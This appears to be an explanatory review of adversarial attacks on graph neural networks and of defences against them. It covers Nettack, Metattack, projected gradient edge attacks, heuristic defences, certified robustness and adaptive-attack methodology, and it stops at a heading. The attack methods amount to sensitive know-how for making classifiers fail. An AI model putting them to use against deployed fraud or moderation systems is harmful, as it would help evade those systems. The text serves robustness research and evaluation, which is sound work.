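# Why defences for graph neural networks keep being broken, and what certified robustness offers instead

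## Graph neural networks, attacks on them, and how robustness is bounded

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as papers that cite each other or accounts that send each other money. It classifies individual nodes or whole networks by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. Because the links carry information, a GNN is usually more accurate than a classifier that treats each node in isolation. However, an attacker can also exploit the links. A fraudster may be able to make an account pass as honest by sending a few payments to well-chosen partners, without altering the account's own details.

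Research on such attacks began in 2018, when *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) presented Nettack, which makes a GNN misclassify one chosen node by changing a few links or features. Other researchers responded with defences, and then with attacks on those defences. Separate work produces robustness certificates, which are proofs that no attack within a stated limit can change a given prediction.

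### Node classification and the graph convolutional network

In node classification, the data consist of a single graph with $n$ nodes. Some nodes have known class labels, but most do not, and the task is to infer the missing labels. The graph's edges are recorded in an $n \times n$ adjacency matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and 0 otherwise. Most work in this literature treats edges as undirected, so $A_{ij}=A_{ji}$. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node. In a citation graph, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, each row of $X$ records which words of a fixed vocabulary occur in the paper, and the class is the paper's topic.

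The standard model is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. One layer turns a table of node values $H$ (at the start, $H=X$) into a new table:

$$H' = \sigma(\hat{A} H W), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$$

Here $W$ is a matrix of weights learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding the identity matrix $I$ links every node to itself, so that its own features count. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds each node's number of links $\tilde{d}_i$, including the self-link. For node $i$, the formula is a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours, in which neighbour $j$ has weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i\tilde{d}_j}$.

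Suppose papers 1 and 2 are about machine learning and paper 3 is about theory. Suppose also that multiplying by $W$ reduces each paper's words to one score, positive for machine learning and negative for theory, and that the scores are −0.2, 1 and −1. Judged by its words alone, paper 1 would be narrowly misclassified as theory. A citation links papers 1 and 2, while paper 3 is linked to neither. Counting self-links, papers 1 and 2 have two links each, so all the weights between them are 1/2. Leaving out $\sigma$, the new score of paper 1 is (−0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.4, which correctly classifies it as machine learning.

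Now suppose someone adds an edge between papers 1 and 3. Paper 1 then has three links and the others have two, so paper 1's score becomes −0.2/3 + 1/√6 − 1/√6, or about −0.07. The contributions of its two neighbours cancel out and it is misclassified, while papers 2 and 3 are still classified correctly. A node's margin is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class. In this two-class example, paper 1's single score serves as its margin, which fell from 0.4 to below zero.

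A GCN normally has two layers, so its prediction for a node draws on nodes up to two links away. An attacker can therefore change a node's predicted class without altering the node or any of its edges.

Real GCNs are not much more robust than the toy one. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, attacked nodes that a carefully tuned GCN had classified correctly, making only one change per node. The most effective attack they compared, applied after training, made the GCN misclassify 32% of the target nodes on Cora and 35% on Citeseer, both citation graphs.

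### What the attacker may change, know and want

A threat model defines what an attacker may change, knows and wants. The attacker may target one node (a local attack) or try to lower accuracy on the whole test set with one altered graph (a global attack).

Attacks also differ in when they change the graph. An evasion attack changes it after training, so the model's weights stay the same. A poisoning attack changes it before training, so the model learns from the altered graph. Which is realistic depends on how people use the model. In the transductive setting, which Kipf and Welling used, the training graph includes the test nodes with their features and edges, but not their labels. In the inductive setting, the test nodes appear only after training. Zügner and colleagues pointed out that a transductive model has to be trained on the same graph it will classify, so anyone who tampers with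 that graph is poisoning the training data. Evasion fits the inductive setting better. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) shows that, under evasion in the transductive setting, a model could be perfectly robust without losing accuracy by memorising its answers for the clean graph.

Attackers differ in how much they know. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and the labels, and a black-box attacker has neither. In between, a grey-box attacker has the training data and can train a substitute model on them. A transfer attack is computed on a substitute, most often an undefended GCN, and then applied to the real target. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. Few real attackers know that much, but assuming they do is useful because a defence that survives an informed attacker is less likely to have a weakness that an uninformed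 one could find by chance.

The budget $\Delta$ is the largest number of changes the attacker may make. This literature mostly counts edges added or deleted. Each such flip alters two entries of the symmetric matrix $A$, so if $\tilde{A}$ is the altered matrix, the limit reads

$$\|\tilde{A}-A\|_0 \le 2\Delta,$$

where the left side counts the entries in which the two matrices differ. Global budgets are usually a percentage of all edges in the graph, and local ones a percentage of the target's own links: at 70%, a node with ten neighbours faces up to seven flips.

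The budget is a proxy for a requirement that is harder to define, that the change be small enough to escape notice and leave the node's true class the same. A limit on the change in each pixel does this fairly well for photographs, but it is less clear what counts as a small change to a graph. Zügner and colleagues also required the altered graph to keep nearly the same distribution of links per node. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, found that this requirement hardly weakened their attacks, and many later studies use the budget alone. Attackers can also change features, though few defences address that case.

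With these terms the attacker's task becomes an optimisation problem. Write $f_\theta$ for a GNN with parameters $\theta$, $y$ for the labels, and $\ell$ for a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. For evasion, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\tilde{A}}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde{A},X),y\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A,X),y\big),$$

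where $\tilde{A}$ ranges over all graphs within the budget. Training has happened on the clean $A$, so $\theta^*$ is a constant. For poisoning, the training graph changes as well:

$$\max_{\tilde{A}}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde{A},X),y\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\tilde{A},X),y\big).$$

The two lines differ by one tilde, which makes the attack take much more computation. Each candidate graph now leads to its own trained model, so the attacker must solve one optimisation problem inside another, and evaluating even one candidate exactly means training a network from scratch.

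### Why the search is hard

Even the evasion problem has no practical exact solution in general. A graph with $n$ nodes has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that an attacker could link or unlink, which is about 3.1 million for a small citation graph of 2,485 papers. There are more than $10^{1100}$ ways to choose 253 of those pairs, a number equal to 5% of that graph's edges.

Attackers on image classifiers avoid this kind of enumeration by following the gradient, which gives the direction in which a slight change to each pixel would raise the loss. An edge cannot change slightly, so the common workaround treats $A_{ij}$ as a number anywhere between 0 and 1, computes gradients, and then rounds back to a real graph. But a gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal step, whereas a flip changes the entry from 0 to 1 or back. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) shows cases in which a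 flip has the opposite effect to the one the gradient predicts. Storing the gradient also takes memory for every pair of nodes, including the vast majority with no edge between them.

The effect of flipping one edge also depends on which other edges are flipped. In the three-paper example, adding the edge between papers 1 and 3 lowers the margin of paper 1 by 0.47, and deleting the edge between papers 1 and 2 lowers it by 0.6. Doing both lowers it by 1.0, less than the sum of 1.07, because each flip changes the link counts that set the weights of the remaining edges. The difference is small in this example, but in trained GNNs, Akhondzadeh and colleagues found many pairs of edges for which each flip alone moves the loss one way and both together move it the other. An attacker, or a researcher measuring a model's robustness, can therefore miss the most damaging combination by ranking edges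 one by one and taking the top of the list.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and failed attacks

Let $r(\Delta)$ be the lowest accuracy that a model reaches on any graph within budget $\Delta$. Researchers want to know this value but, for the reasons just given, usually can't compute it, so they bound it from above and below.

An attack produces one permitted graph. The model's accuracy on that graph may or may not be the minimum, but it cannot lie below the minimum, so every attack gives an upper bound on $r(\Delta)$. A certificate works from the other side, for instance by bounding a node's margin over all permitted graphs at once. If the bound stays above zero, no attack within the budget can succeed against that node, whatever method the attacker uses. The share of test nodes that are both correctly classified and certified is the certified accuracy, and it is a lower bound:

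$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; r(\Delta) \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Suppose a model classifies 100 test papers correctly, local attacks with two flips each break 30 of them, and certificates at the same budget cover 45. Then between 45 and 70 of the papers are robust at that budget. For the remaining 25, no one has found an attack or proved that none exists. A missing certificate is not evidence of weakness, because the proof method may be too coarse.

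If an attack finds no harmful change, the upper bound on robust accuracy stays at the model's accuracy on the clean graph, which its owner already knew. The result is the same whether no harmful graph exists or the search missed it, and in a search space this large, it could easily have missed one. Akhondzadeh and colleagues replaced gradients with an evolutionary search, which keeps and recombines the most damaging sets of flips, and reduced accuracy by a further 11% or so on average compared with the best earlier attack. The older figures were valid upper bounds, but they overstated the models' robustness.

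The same problem affects comparisons between models. If a defended GNN keeps 75% accuracy under attack and an undefended GCN keeps 70%, both figures are upper bounds on the model's true accuracy under attack, and one may be looser than the other. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) note in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* that many researchers have spent years refining attacks on the GCN, so its estimate is probably closer to the truth than the estimate for a newer defence. Some of a defence's apparent lead may exist only because researchers have put less effort into breaking it.

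### The baseline without edges, and the two citation graphs

Robustness to edge changes is known exactly for one baseline, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that here uses each node's features and ignores the edges. Changing edges before or after training cannot affect it, so its upper and lower bounds both equal its clean accuracy for every attack budget. An attacker who can change features can still fool it.

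Ignoring the edges lowers accuracy. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports 55.9% for a two-layer network without edges (an MLP) and 79.8% for a two-layer GCN. If an attack removes more than this 23.9-point gain, the owner would do better to discard the edges. A small attack can be enough. Zügner and Günnemann changed 5% of the edges of Citeseer before training and pushed a GCN below a baseline that used only node features. A useful defence therefore has to beat both the undefended GCN and, at the attack budgets that matter, the MLP.

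Most of the experiments use two small citation graphs. Mujkanovic and colleagues give these statistics for the versions they used. Homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to belong to the same class, is measured here as the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class.

| | Cora ML | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 2,485 | 2,110 |
| Edges | 5,069 | 3,668 |
| Features per node | 1,433 | 3,703 |
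| Classes | 7 | 6 |
| Average links per node | 4.08 | 3.48 |
| Homophily | 0.804 | 0.736 |

Both graphs are sparse. Only about 0.16% of the possible pairs in Cora ML have an edge, so nearly all the flips an attacker can make are additions. With about four links per paper, one false citation is a sizeable part of the information a GCN has about a paper. Both graphs are also far smaller than a payment network or a social platform. Researchers keep using them partly because most defences are too slow or need too much memory to run on anything much larger, so it is unclear how far the results apply to larger graphs.

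The same dataset name can refer to different graphs. The Cora ML in the table has the same number of features as Kipf and Welling's 2,708-node Cora and looks like its largest connected component. Zügner and Günnemann's "Cora-ML" is a different graph, with 2,810 nodes, 7,981 edges and 2,879 features. A 5% budget on "Cora ML" may therefore allow an attacker 399 edge changes in one paper and 253 in another. Citeseer varies less, with 3,757 edges in Zügner and Günnemann's count and 3,668 in the table.

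## The first attacks and the defences built against them, 2018 to 2021

Three attacks from 2018 and 2019 became the standard tests for later defences: Nettack, Metattack and projected gradient descent on edges. Finding which edges to alter is difficult because edges cannot change gradually and because the model is retrained on a poisoned graph. Each attack handles these two difficulties differently. Researchers found that the false edges in the altered graphs had characteristics in common, and several early defences remove or weaken edges with those characteristics.

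### Nettack: the best single flip, repeated

In Nettack, the local attack of Zügner and colleagues, the attacker first replaces the GCN with a simpler model, a surrogate. A two-layer GCN applies the non-linear function $\sigma$ between its layers. Without $\sigma$, the two weight matrices merge into a single matrix $W$, and the class scores of all nodes are

$$\hat{A}^2 X W.$$

The attacker trains this surrogate on the clean graph and then keeps $W$ fixed. If the target is node $v$ and its original class is $c_0$, Nettack tries to maximise

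$$\max_{c\neq c_0}\,[\hat{A}^2XW]_{v,c}-[\hat{A}^2XW]_{v,c_0},$$

which is the target's margin with the sign reversed. Once this number is positive, the surrogate misclassifies the target.

Edge flips don't change $XW$, so they affect the target only through the target's row of $\hat{A}^2$. Nettack scores each permitted flip by computing the row it would produce, makes the highest-scoring flip, and repeats until it has used up its budget. Multiplying the matrices again for each of thousands of candidates would take too long, so Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry of $\hat{A}^2$ in constant time. The formula works because flipping the edge between nodes $m$ and $n$ changes only those nodes' link counts and the two-step paths through them. The resulting score is exact for the surrogate, whereas some of the gradients the researchers checked had the wrong sign.

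Nettack scores changes to features in a similar way and at each step makes whichever change does more damage. It also rejects changes that are easy to notice. One check fits a power law to the link counts before and after a flip and rejects the flip if the two distributions differ under a strict statistical test. Another allows a new word in a paper only if it tends to occur with words the paper already contains.

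In the main experiment, each of five random data splits had 40 targets that the surrogate had classified correctly: the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest, and 20 chosen at random. The budget allowed two more changes than the target had links. After each attack, Zügner and colleagues trained an ordinary GCN from scratch on the altered graph. On Cora-ML, the share of targets that the GCN classified correctly fell from 90% to 1%. Linking the targets to random nodes of other classes left 61% correct, so much of the damage comes from choosing the right partners. However, the budget was generous, because a paper with three citations faced five changes, enough to outnumber its real neighbours.

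Nettack never revisits a flip, so it can miss combinations of flips that are harmful only together. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) notes that it is also slow on large graphs. Even so, Ngo and colleagues included it among the attacks in their 2026 benchmark.

### Metattack: gradients through training

Nettack's surrogate keeps the weights from training on the clean graph, although the real model will be trained on the altered one. Metattack, a global attack that Zügner and Günnemann published in 2019, accounts for this retraining.

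The method comes from research on tuning a training procedure automatically. A setting such as the learning rate affects the final loss, so researchers can compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the setting and use it to adjust the setting. Zügner and Günnemann treated the adjacency matrix as another setting and adjusted it to increase the final loss.

Training by gradient descent is a series of small steps,

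$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(A,X),y\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The graph $A$ enters every step. After $T$ steps, the attacker's loss therefore depends on $A$ both directly and through the learned weights:

$$\frac{d\,\ell_{\text{attack}}}{dA}=\frac{\partial\,\ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial A}+\frac{\partial\,\ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial\theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}.$$

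The first term is the gradient that an evasion attacker would use, with the weights held fixed. The second term measures how a change to the graph would change the weights. Computing the second term requires working backwards through all $T$ training steps, which takes a lot of time and memory.

Metattack multiplies each entry of this gradient by $1-2A_{ij}$, which reverses the sign where an edge already exists, because an existing edge can only be deleted. It then adds or deletes the edge between the two nodes with the highest value and trains the surrogate again from new random weights. On Zügner and Günnemann's Cora-ML, a 5% budget of 399 changes takes about 399 training runs of 100 steps each.

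The attacker does not know the labels of the test nodes. In the most effective version of the attack, the attacker trains a model on the clean graph, uses its predictions as labels for the test nodes, and tries to raise the loss measured against those labels.

Metattack raised the error of a GCN on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 24.5% by changing 5% of the edges. It works mainly by making the model learn bad weights. In an experiment with 25% of the edges changed, weights trained on the clean graph lost only about two percentage points of accuracy on the altered graph, but weights trained on the altered graph classified only about half of the nodes correctly, even on the clean graph.

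### Projected gradient descent: all flips at once

Nettack and Metattack commit to one flip at a time. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, adjusted all possible flips together. They gave each pair of nodes a number $s_{ij}$ between 0 (leave the pair alone) and 1 (flip it), so that the altered matrix has entries

$$\tilde{A}_{ij}=A_{ij}+(1-2A_{ij})\,s_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{i<j}s_{ij}\le\Delta.$$

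Each round begins with a gradient step, which moves every $s_{ij}$ in the direction that raises the loss. This may take some values outside the range from 0 to 1 or push their sum over the budget $\Delta$. A projection then moves them to the nearest permitted values. It subtracts the same number $\mu$ from each value, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The number $\mu$ is just large enough to bring the final sum within the budget.

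Suppose the budget is one flip and a gradient step leaves three pairs at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. These add up to 1.8, which is over the budget, so the projection subtracts about 0.27 from each, leaving roughly 0.63, 0.33 and 0.03. Over many rounds, the pairs that do the most damage take up a growing share of the budget.

After 200 rounds, the attack treats each pair's number as the probability of flipping that pair. It draws 20 random graphs using these probabilities, discards any that exceed the budget, and keeps the most damaging of the rest. This sampling can weaken the attack, because a graph with fractional edges may fool the model even if no real graph close to it does.

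Xu and colleagues ran this as an evasion attack on a GCN. With 5% of the edges changed, the GCN's error on Cora rose from 18.2% to 28.0%. A greedy attack that flipped one edge at a time raised the same fixed model's error to 25.2%. These figures cannot be compared with Metattack's 24.5%, because the two experiments used different versions of Cora and different numbers of labelled nodes, and only Metattack's involved retraining. Xu and colleagues also trained a more robust GCN on graphs altered by their attack, an early form of graph adversarial training.

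### The traces these attacks left

Zügner and Günnemann found that about 81% of Metattack's changes to Cora-ML were edge insertions and 19% were deletions. Insertions between nodes of different classes made up 71.4% of all changes.

About 88% of Metattack's insertions joined papers of different classes, despite the graph's homophily. This is more informative than the high share of insertions. The graph is so sparse that random flips would almost always be insertions, and Metattack deletes edges far more often than random flips would.

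A defender does not know the classes of the test nodes but can compare their features. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, did this with the Jaccard similarity. For two papers $u$ and $v$, it is the number of words they share divided by the number of words that occur in at least one of them:

$$J_{uv}=\frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}}.$$

$M_{11}$ counts the words in both papers, and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count the words in only one. If one abstract contains "graph", "network" and "attack" and another contains "graph", "theorem" and "proof", they share one of five distinct words, so the similarity is 0.2.

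Wu and colleagues found that attacks greatly increased the number of neighbours with low similarity to the target. In one example, Nettack attacked a paper in Cora-ML that had three edges. It deleted the edge to a paper with similarity 0.113 and added edges to two papers that shared no words with the target. Wu and colleagues also found that changing features alone usually failed. A GCN combines whole rows of the feature matrix, so one new edge to an unrelated paper affects every feature, while changing a word affects only one.

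Another trace appears in the spectrum of the adjacency matrix. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns,

$$A=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top,$$

where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are vectors and the numbers $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0$ are the singular values, which measure how much each pattern contributes. The patterns with large singular values describe the broad structure of the graph, such as densely linked groups. Those with small values hold the detail, which researchers also call the high-frequency part. Nettack mainly changes the small singular values, according to *DeepRobust* (2020), a paper on a software library of attacks and defences. A likely reason is that a few edges between otherwise unrelated papers add detail without changing the broad structure.

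None of these traces fully explains why the attacks are harmful. Zügner and Günnemann tested a simple baseline that used all the true labels to delete edges within classes and insert edges between them. With the same 5% budget, it raised the GCN's error to only 18.0%, while Metattack raised it to 24.5%. They also compared Metattack's inserted edges with real ones by path length, centrality and link counts, but found no clear difference and left open what makes the inserted edges so damaging.

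The traces also reflect which attacks work best against an undefended GCN. The threat model does not require an attacker to insert edges between dissimilar nodes, and an attacker who knows that a defence removes such edges can look for others.

### Defences that repair the graph

Mujkanovic and colleagues later sorted 49 published defences by approach and selected seven for close study, in most cases the most cited of each kind. All seven are heuristic, which means they have been tested against particular attacks but come with no proof that other attacks would fail. Three are designed to repair the graph itself.

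Jaccard-GCN, from Wu and colleagues, computes the Jaccard similarity of every pair of linked nodes, deletes edges whose similarity is below a threshold, and trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph. In their experiments, they deleted only edges with a similarity of zero.

They derived this rule from a more complicated defence. They used Nettack on a paper that the GCN had classified with great confidence, and the retrained GCN misclassified it with a confidence of 0.998. They then let the GCN learn a weight for each edge during training. It classified the paper correctly again, with a confidence of 0.912, and gave low weights to most of the edges between dissimilar papers. Deleting those edges in advance seemed likely to give much the same benefit and required only one pass through the edge list.

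Wu and colleagues tested the rule on 40 target nodes per dataset. Under Nettack, the defence raised the share of targets classified correctly from 2.5% to 60% on Cora-ML and from 2.5% to 77.5% on Citeseer. Accuracy on the clean graphs hardly changed, falling from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML. The other three attacks, all based on gradients, gave similar results, and Wu and colleagues concluded that the defence was independent of the attack. But all of these attacks targeted an undefended GCN, so none was designed to avoid adding edges between nodes with zero similarity. Even so, Nettack caused the defended model to misclassify 16 of the 40 Cora-ML targets. The rule also needs node features, and in a graph of text documents, a false edge can survive if a single common word appears in both documents.

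SVD-GCN, which Entezari and colleagues proposed in 2020, is based on the spectral trace and ignores the features. It keeps only the $r$ largest singular values and gives the GCN the resulting approximation in place of $A$:

$$A_r=\sum_{k=1}^{r}\sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top.$$

If ten papers all cite each other and two others are linked only to each other, the matrix, counting self-links, has two non-zero singular values, 10 for the large group and 2 for the pair. With $r=1$, the group stays intact and the link within the pair disappears. The defence has worked if that link was false, but the model has lost useful information if it was genuine. *DefenseVGAE* (2020), a paper on a rival defence, reported that SVD-GCN did not always perform well on clean data, and this loss of genuine detail may be one reason.

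ProGNN, which Jin and colleagues published in 2020, combines both ideas. It learns a new weighted graph $S$ together with the weights of the GNN. In outline, it minimises

$$\ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(S,X),y\big)+\lambda_1\|S-A\|_F^2+\lambda_2\|S\|_1+\lambda_3\|S\|_*+\lambda_4\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\,\|x_i-x_j\|^2.$$

The first term rewards correct predictions on the labelled nodes, and the second keeps $S$ close to the graph the defender received. The third favours few edges. The fourth is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of $S$, and it favours a simple overall structure. The last term penalises edges between nodes with different features $x_i$ and $x_j$. $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_4$ set the importance of each aim. Training alternates between improving the GNN's weights and improving $S$, keeping the other fixed each time.

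Unlike the fixed rules of Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN, this lets the model keep an unusual edge if it helps predict the labels. But Mujkanovic and colleagues found ProGNN very slow to train because of the nuclear norm.

### Defences that change how neighbours count

The other four defences leave the edge list mostly unchanged and limit how much a false neighbour can influence a node.

An ordinary GCN represents each node in its hidden layer as a list of numbers. RGCN, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces each number with a probability distribution that has a mean and a variance. When it combines neighbours, it gives less weight to values with high variance, and it computes the training loss from random samples of the final distributions. *I-GCN* (2020) explains that Zhu and colleagues expected attacked nodes to have high variance, so that their neighbours would largely disregard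 them. *AHSG* (2024) summarises the claim as being that such distributions can absorb the effect of an attack. This depends on the model learning high variances for the attacked nodes, because RGCN has no separate way to identify them.

GNNGuard applies the idea behind Jaccard-GCN inside the network. At every layer, it compares the current values $h_i$ and $h_j$ of two linked nodes by their cosine similarity,

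$$\cos(h_i,h_j)=\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|},$$

which is 1 when the two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. It filters out edges with low similarity and smooths the results from one layer to the next, so that an edge's influence does not jump abruptly. Because the comparison uses what the network has computed so far, two papers on the same topic can count as similar even if they share few words. The comparison is also open to manipulation, though, since each node's values already contain contributions from its neighbours, false ones included.

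Soft-Median-GDC, which Geisler and colleagues published in 2021, changes how a GNN averages the values a node receives from its neighbours. Suppose these values are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and an attacker adds a neighbour with the value −5. The mean drops from 0.9 to about −0.58, but the median only moves from 0.9 to 0.85. An extreme value can move the mean by any amount, but the median stays within the range of the genuine values as long as they are in the majority.

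The ordinary median is hard to train with because small changes to most of the inputs do not affect it, so the gradients for those inputs are zero. Soft-Median-GDC uses a smooth approximation that gives most weight to values near the median. GDC, or graph diffusion convolution, is a preprocessing step that adds links between nodes joined by short paths and drops the weakest of the resulting connections.

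The protection is weakest where a node has few neighbours. A paper with two citations has three genuine values, counting its own, so three false edges are enough to match them. Papers in the usual test graphs average about four links, so an attacker who concentrates on one node can reach that point with few false edges.

In an earlier defence, *Adversarial Defense Framework for Graph Neural Network*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared the sum, maximum and mean as ways of combining neighbours, and chose the mean because it was the least sensitive to small changes. They also wrote that there was no existing work on defending graph models, although Jaccard-GCN had appeared earlier that year.

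GRAND changes the training. It makes several copies of the data and in each one sets randomly chosen features to zero. It then spreads the features of every copy along the edges,

$$\bar{X}=AX+A^2X+\cdots,$$

so that each node's row mixes information from neighbours at several distances. An MLP classifies the nodes from $\bar{X}$. Besides the usual loss on labelled nodes, training penalises the MLP when its predictions for the same node differ between copies. The model thus learns not to depend on any small part of a node's neighbourhood, which should make it less sensitive to a few false neighbours. GRAND does not look for a particular trace, so it has no filter for an attacker to slip past. On the other hand, it has no means of telling a false edge from a real one.

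### How the authors tested their defences

The table compares the seven defences. Its last column is based on Wu and colleagues' description of their own experiments and, for the other six defences, on Mujkanovic and colleagues' account.

| Defence | Rule | Trace or principle | Original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Delete edges between nodes with little feature overlap | Attacks link dissimilar nodes | Nettack and three gradient attacks, with retraining |
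| SVD-GCN | Keep only the largest singular values of $A$ | Nettack mainly changes the small ones | Poisoning, including a modified Nettack aimed at the defence |
| ProGNN | Learn a cleaned graph together with the GNN | Real graphs are sparse, have a simple broad structure and link similar nodes | Evasion and poisoning |
| RGCN | Give less weight to values with high variance | Attacked nodes should have high variance | Evasion and poisoning |
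| GNNGuard | Filter edges by cosine similarity at every layer | Attacks link dissimilar nodes | Poisoning |
| GRAND | Train for equal predictions on randomly thinned copies | Predictions should not depend on a few neighbours | Poisoning |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replace the average over neighbours with a smooth median | A minority of extreme values barely moves a median | Evasion and poisoning, including greedy and projected gradient attacks on the defence |

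Mujkanovic and colleagues list Jaccard-GCN as tested only against evasion, but Wu and colleagues describe retraining the model after each attack, which means they tested it against poisoning.

Most tests of graph defences in this period used transfer attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues found the practice so common that many papers did not mention it. The altered graphs usually came from Nettack or Metattack, which both attack a linearised GCN. Where a paper named projected gradient descent without further detail, that attack was almost certainly run on an undefended GCN too.

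Researchers tested this way because running an existing attack on a GCN and reusing the result took far less work than designing a new attack. Nettack's fast update formula holds only for $\hat{A}^2XW$, and Metattack needs a gradient through every step of training. A defence that deletes edges by a threshold or recomputes singular values invalidates the formula and disrupts the gradient.

Two of the seven defences are partial exceptions. Entezari and colleagues tried to defeat their own defence, SVD-GCN. They put the flips that Nettack had made into a separate matrix, replaced that matrix's largest singular values and their vectors with those of the clean graph, and added the result to $A$, so that the low-rank approximation would keep the change. The attack harmed SVD-GCN, but it produces a matrix full of fractional entries, which does not correspond to any real graph within the budget.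 Even without the usual limits, it did less damage than the attack that Mujkanovic and colleagues later designed within them.

Geisler and colleagues tested their Soft-Median-GDC defence by running greedy and projected gradient attacks directly on the defended model. The attacks used the model's own gradients, so the tests count as adaptive. Mujkanovic and colleagues still lowered the robustness estimate with stronger attacks of the same general kind.

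## How an attack is designed against a known defence

Researchers working on image classifiers stopped trusting transfer attacks as tests because defences that passed them kept failing against attacks designed for each specific defence. Graph researchers were still relying on transfer attacks at the time. Many of the methods that Mujkanovic and colleagues later used against graph defences come from the work on image classifiers.

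### Where the standard comes from

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but a classifier gets it wrong. Classifiers proved hard to protect against such images, so several groups built detectors to reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten of these detectors. They distinguished attackers who do not know that a detector exists from attackers who know the detector and its parameters. An attack of the first kind corresponds to a transfer attack on a graph defence.

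One detector was a second neural network trained to tell altered images of handwritten digits from genuine ones. It caught 98% of the altered images when the attack didn't take it into account. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and the detector into a single function, with "altered" as an eleventh class beside the ten digits, and ran an ordinary attack on that function. The attack succeeded every time, and the average change it had to make to an image was only slightly larger than without the detector, a distance of 2.31 instead of 2.05.

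The same construction failed at first against another detector, which ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and rejected images whose predictions varied. The detector still caught 60% of the altered images. Carlini and Wagner traced the problem to their own loss, which was badly scaled for gradient descent. They switched to a loss that was low when many randomly thinned copies of the network predicted the same wrong class, and this attack fooled the detector 98% of the time. Judging the detector by the first attempt alone would have greatly overrated it, though it did force the changes to small colour photographs to be about five times as large as before.

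In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner identified a common reason why defences are wrongly judged to be robust. They examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, all of which had been presented as able to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the gradient gives the attacker no useful direction even though images that fool the model exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed attacks that broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

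Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero, but a larger change can still alter the prediction. Athalye and colleagues ran the defence unchanged to compute the prediction, then replaced the rounding step with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Because a rounded pixel is close to the original, the approximation can be the original pixel itself. When a defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. When a long chain of computations made the gradient vanish or explode, they rewrote the input in terms of another variable so that the gradient no longer passed through the chain.

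They also listed checks for whether bad gradients are weakening an attack. An attack with many gradient steps should do better than one with a single step, and access to the model should help the attacker. Random search should not find harmful images where a gradient attack finds none. A larger budget should raise the success rate, and with unlimited changes every image classifier should fail. This last check does not carry over to graphs, as the MLP baseline shows.

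By 2020, nearly all new image defences had been tested against some adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the defences they chose. The designers of these defences had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and needed no new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen.

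Graph researchers knew about obfuscated gradients, but some took them as a reason to prefer transfer attacks. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) computed its attacks on an undefended GCN, partly so that a defended model could not look robust just by hiding its gradients. This also meant that all models were tested on the same altered edges. But because those edges were chosen to harm the undefended GCN, a defended model could still look more robust than it was.

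Using a substitute can weaken an attack even when the target model has no defence. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) attacked single nodes of arXiv, a citation graph of about 169,000 papers, with a budget of a quarter of each node's links. Direct attacks on a GCN succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 58% for an earlier method that uses a simplified substitute to choose which edges to change. The earlier method also searches only part of the graph, so the substitute does not account for the whole gap. On Cora ML, the two methods were almost equally successful at the same budget.

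### Six steps for graphs

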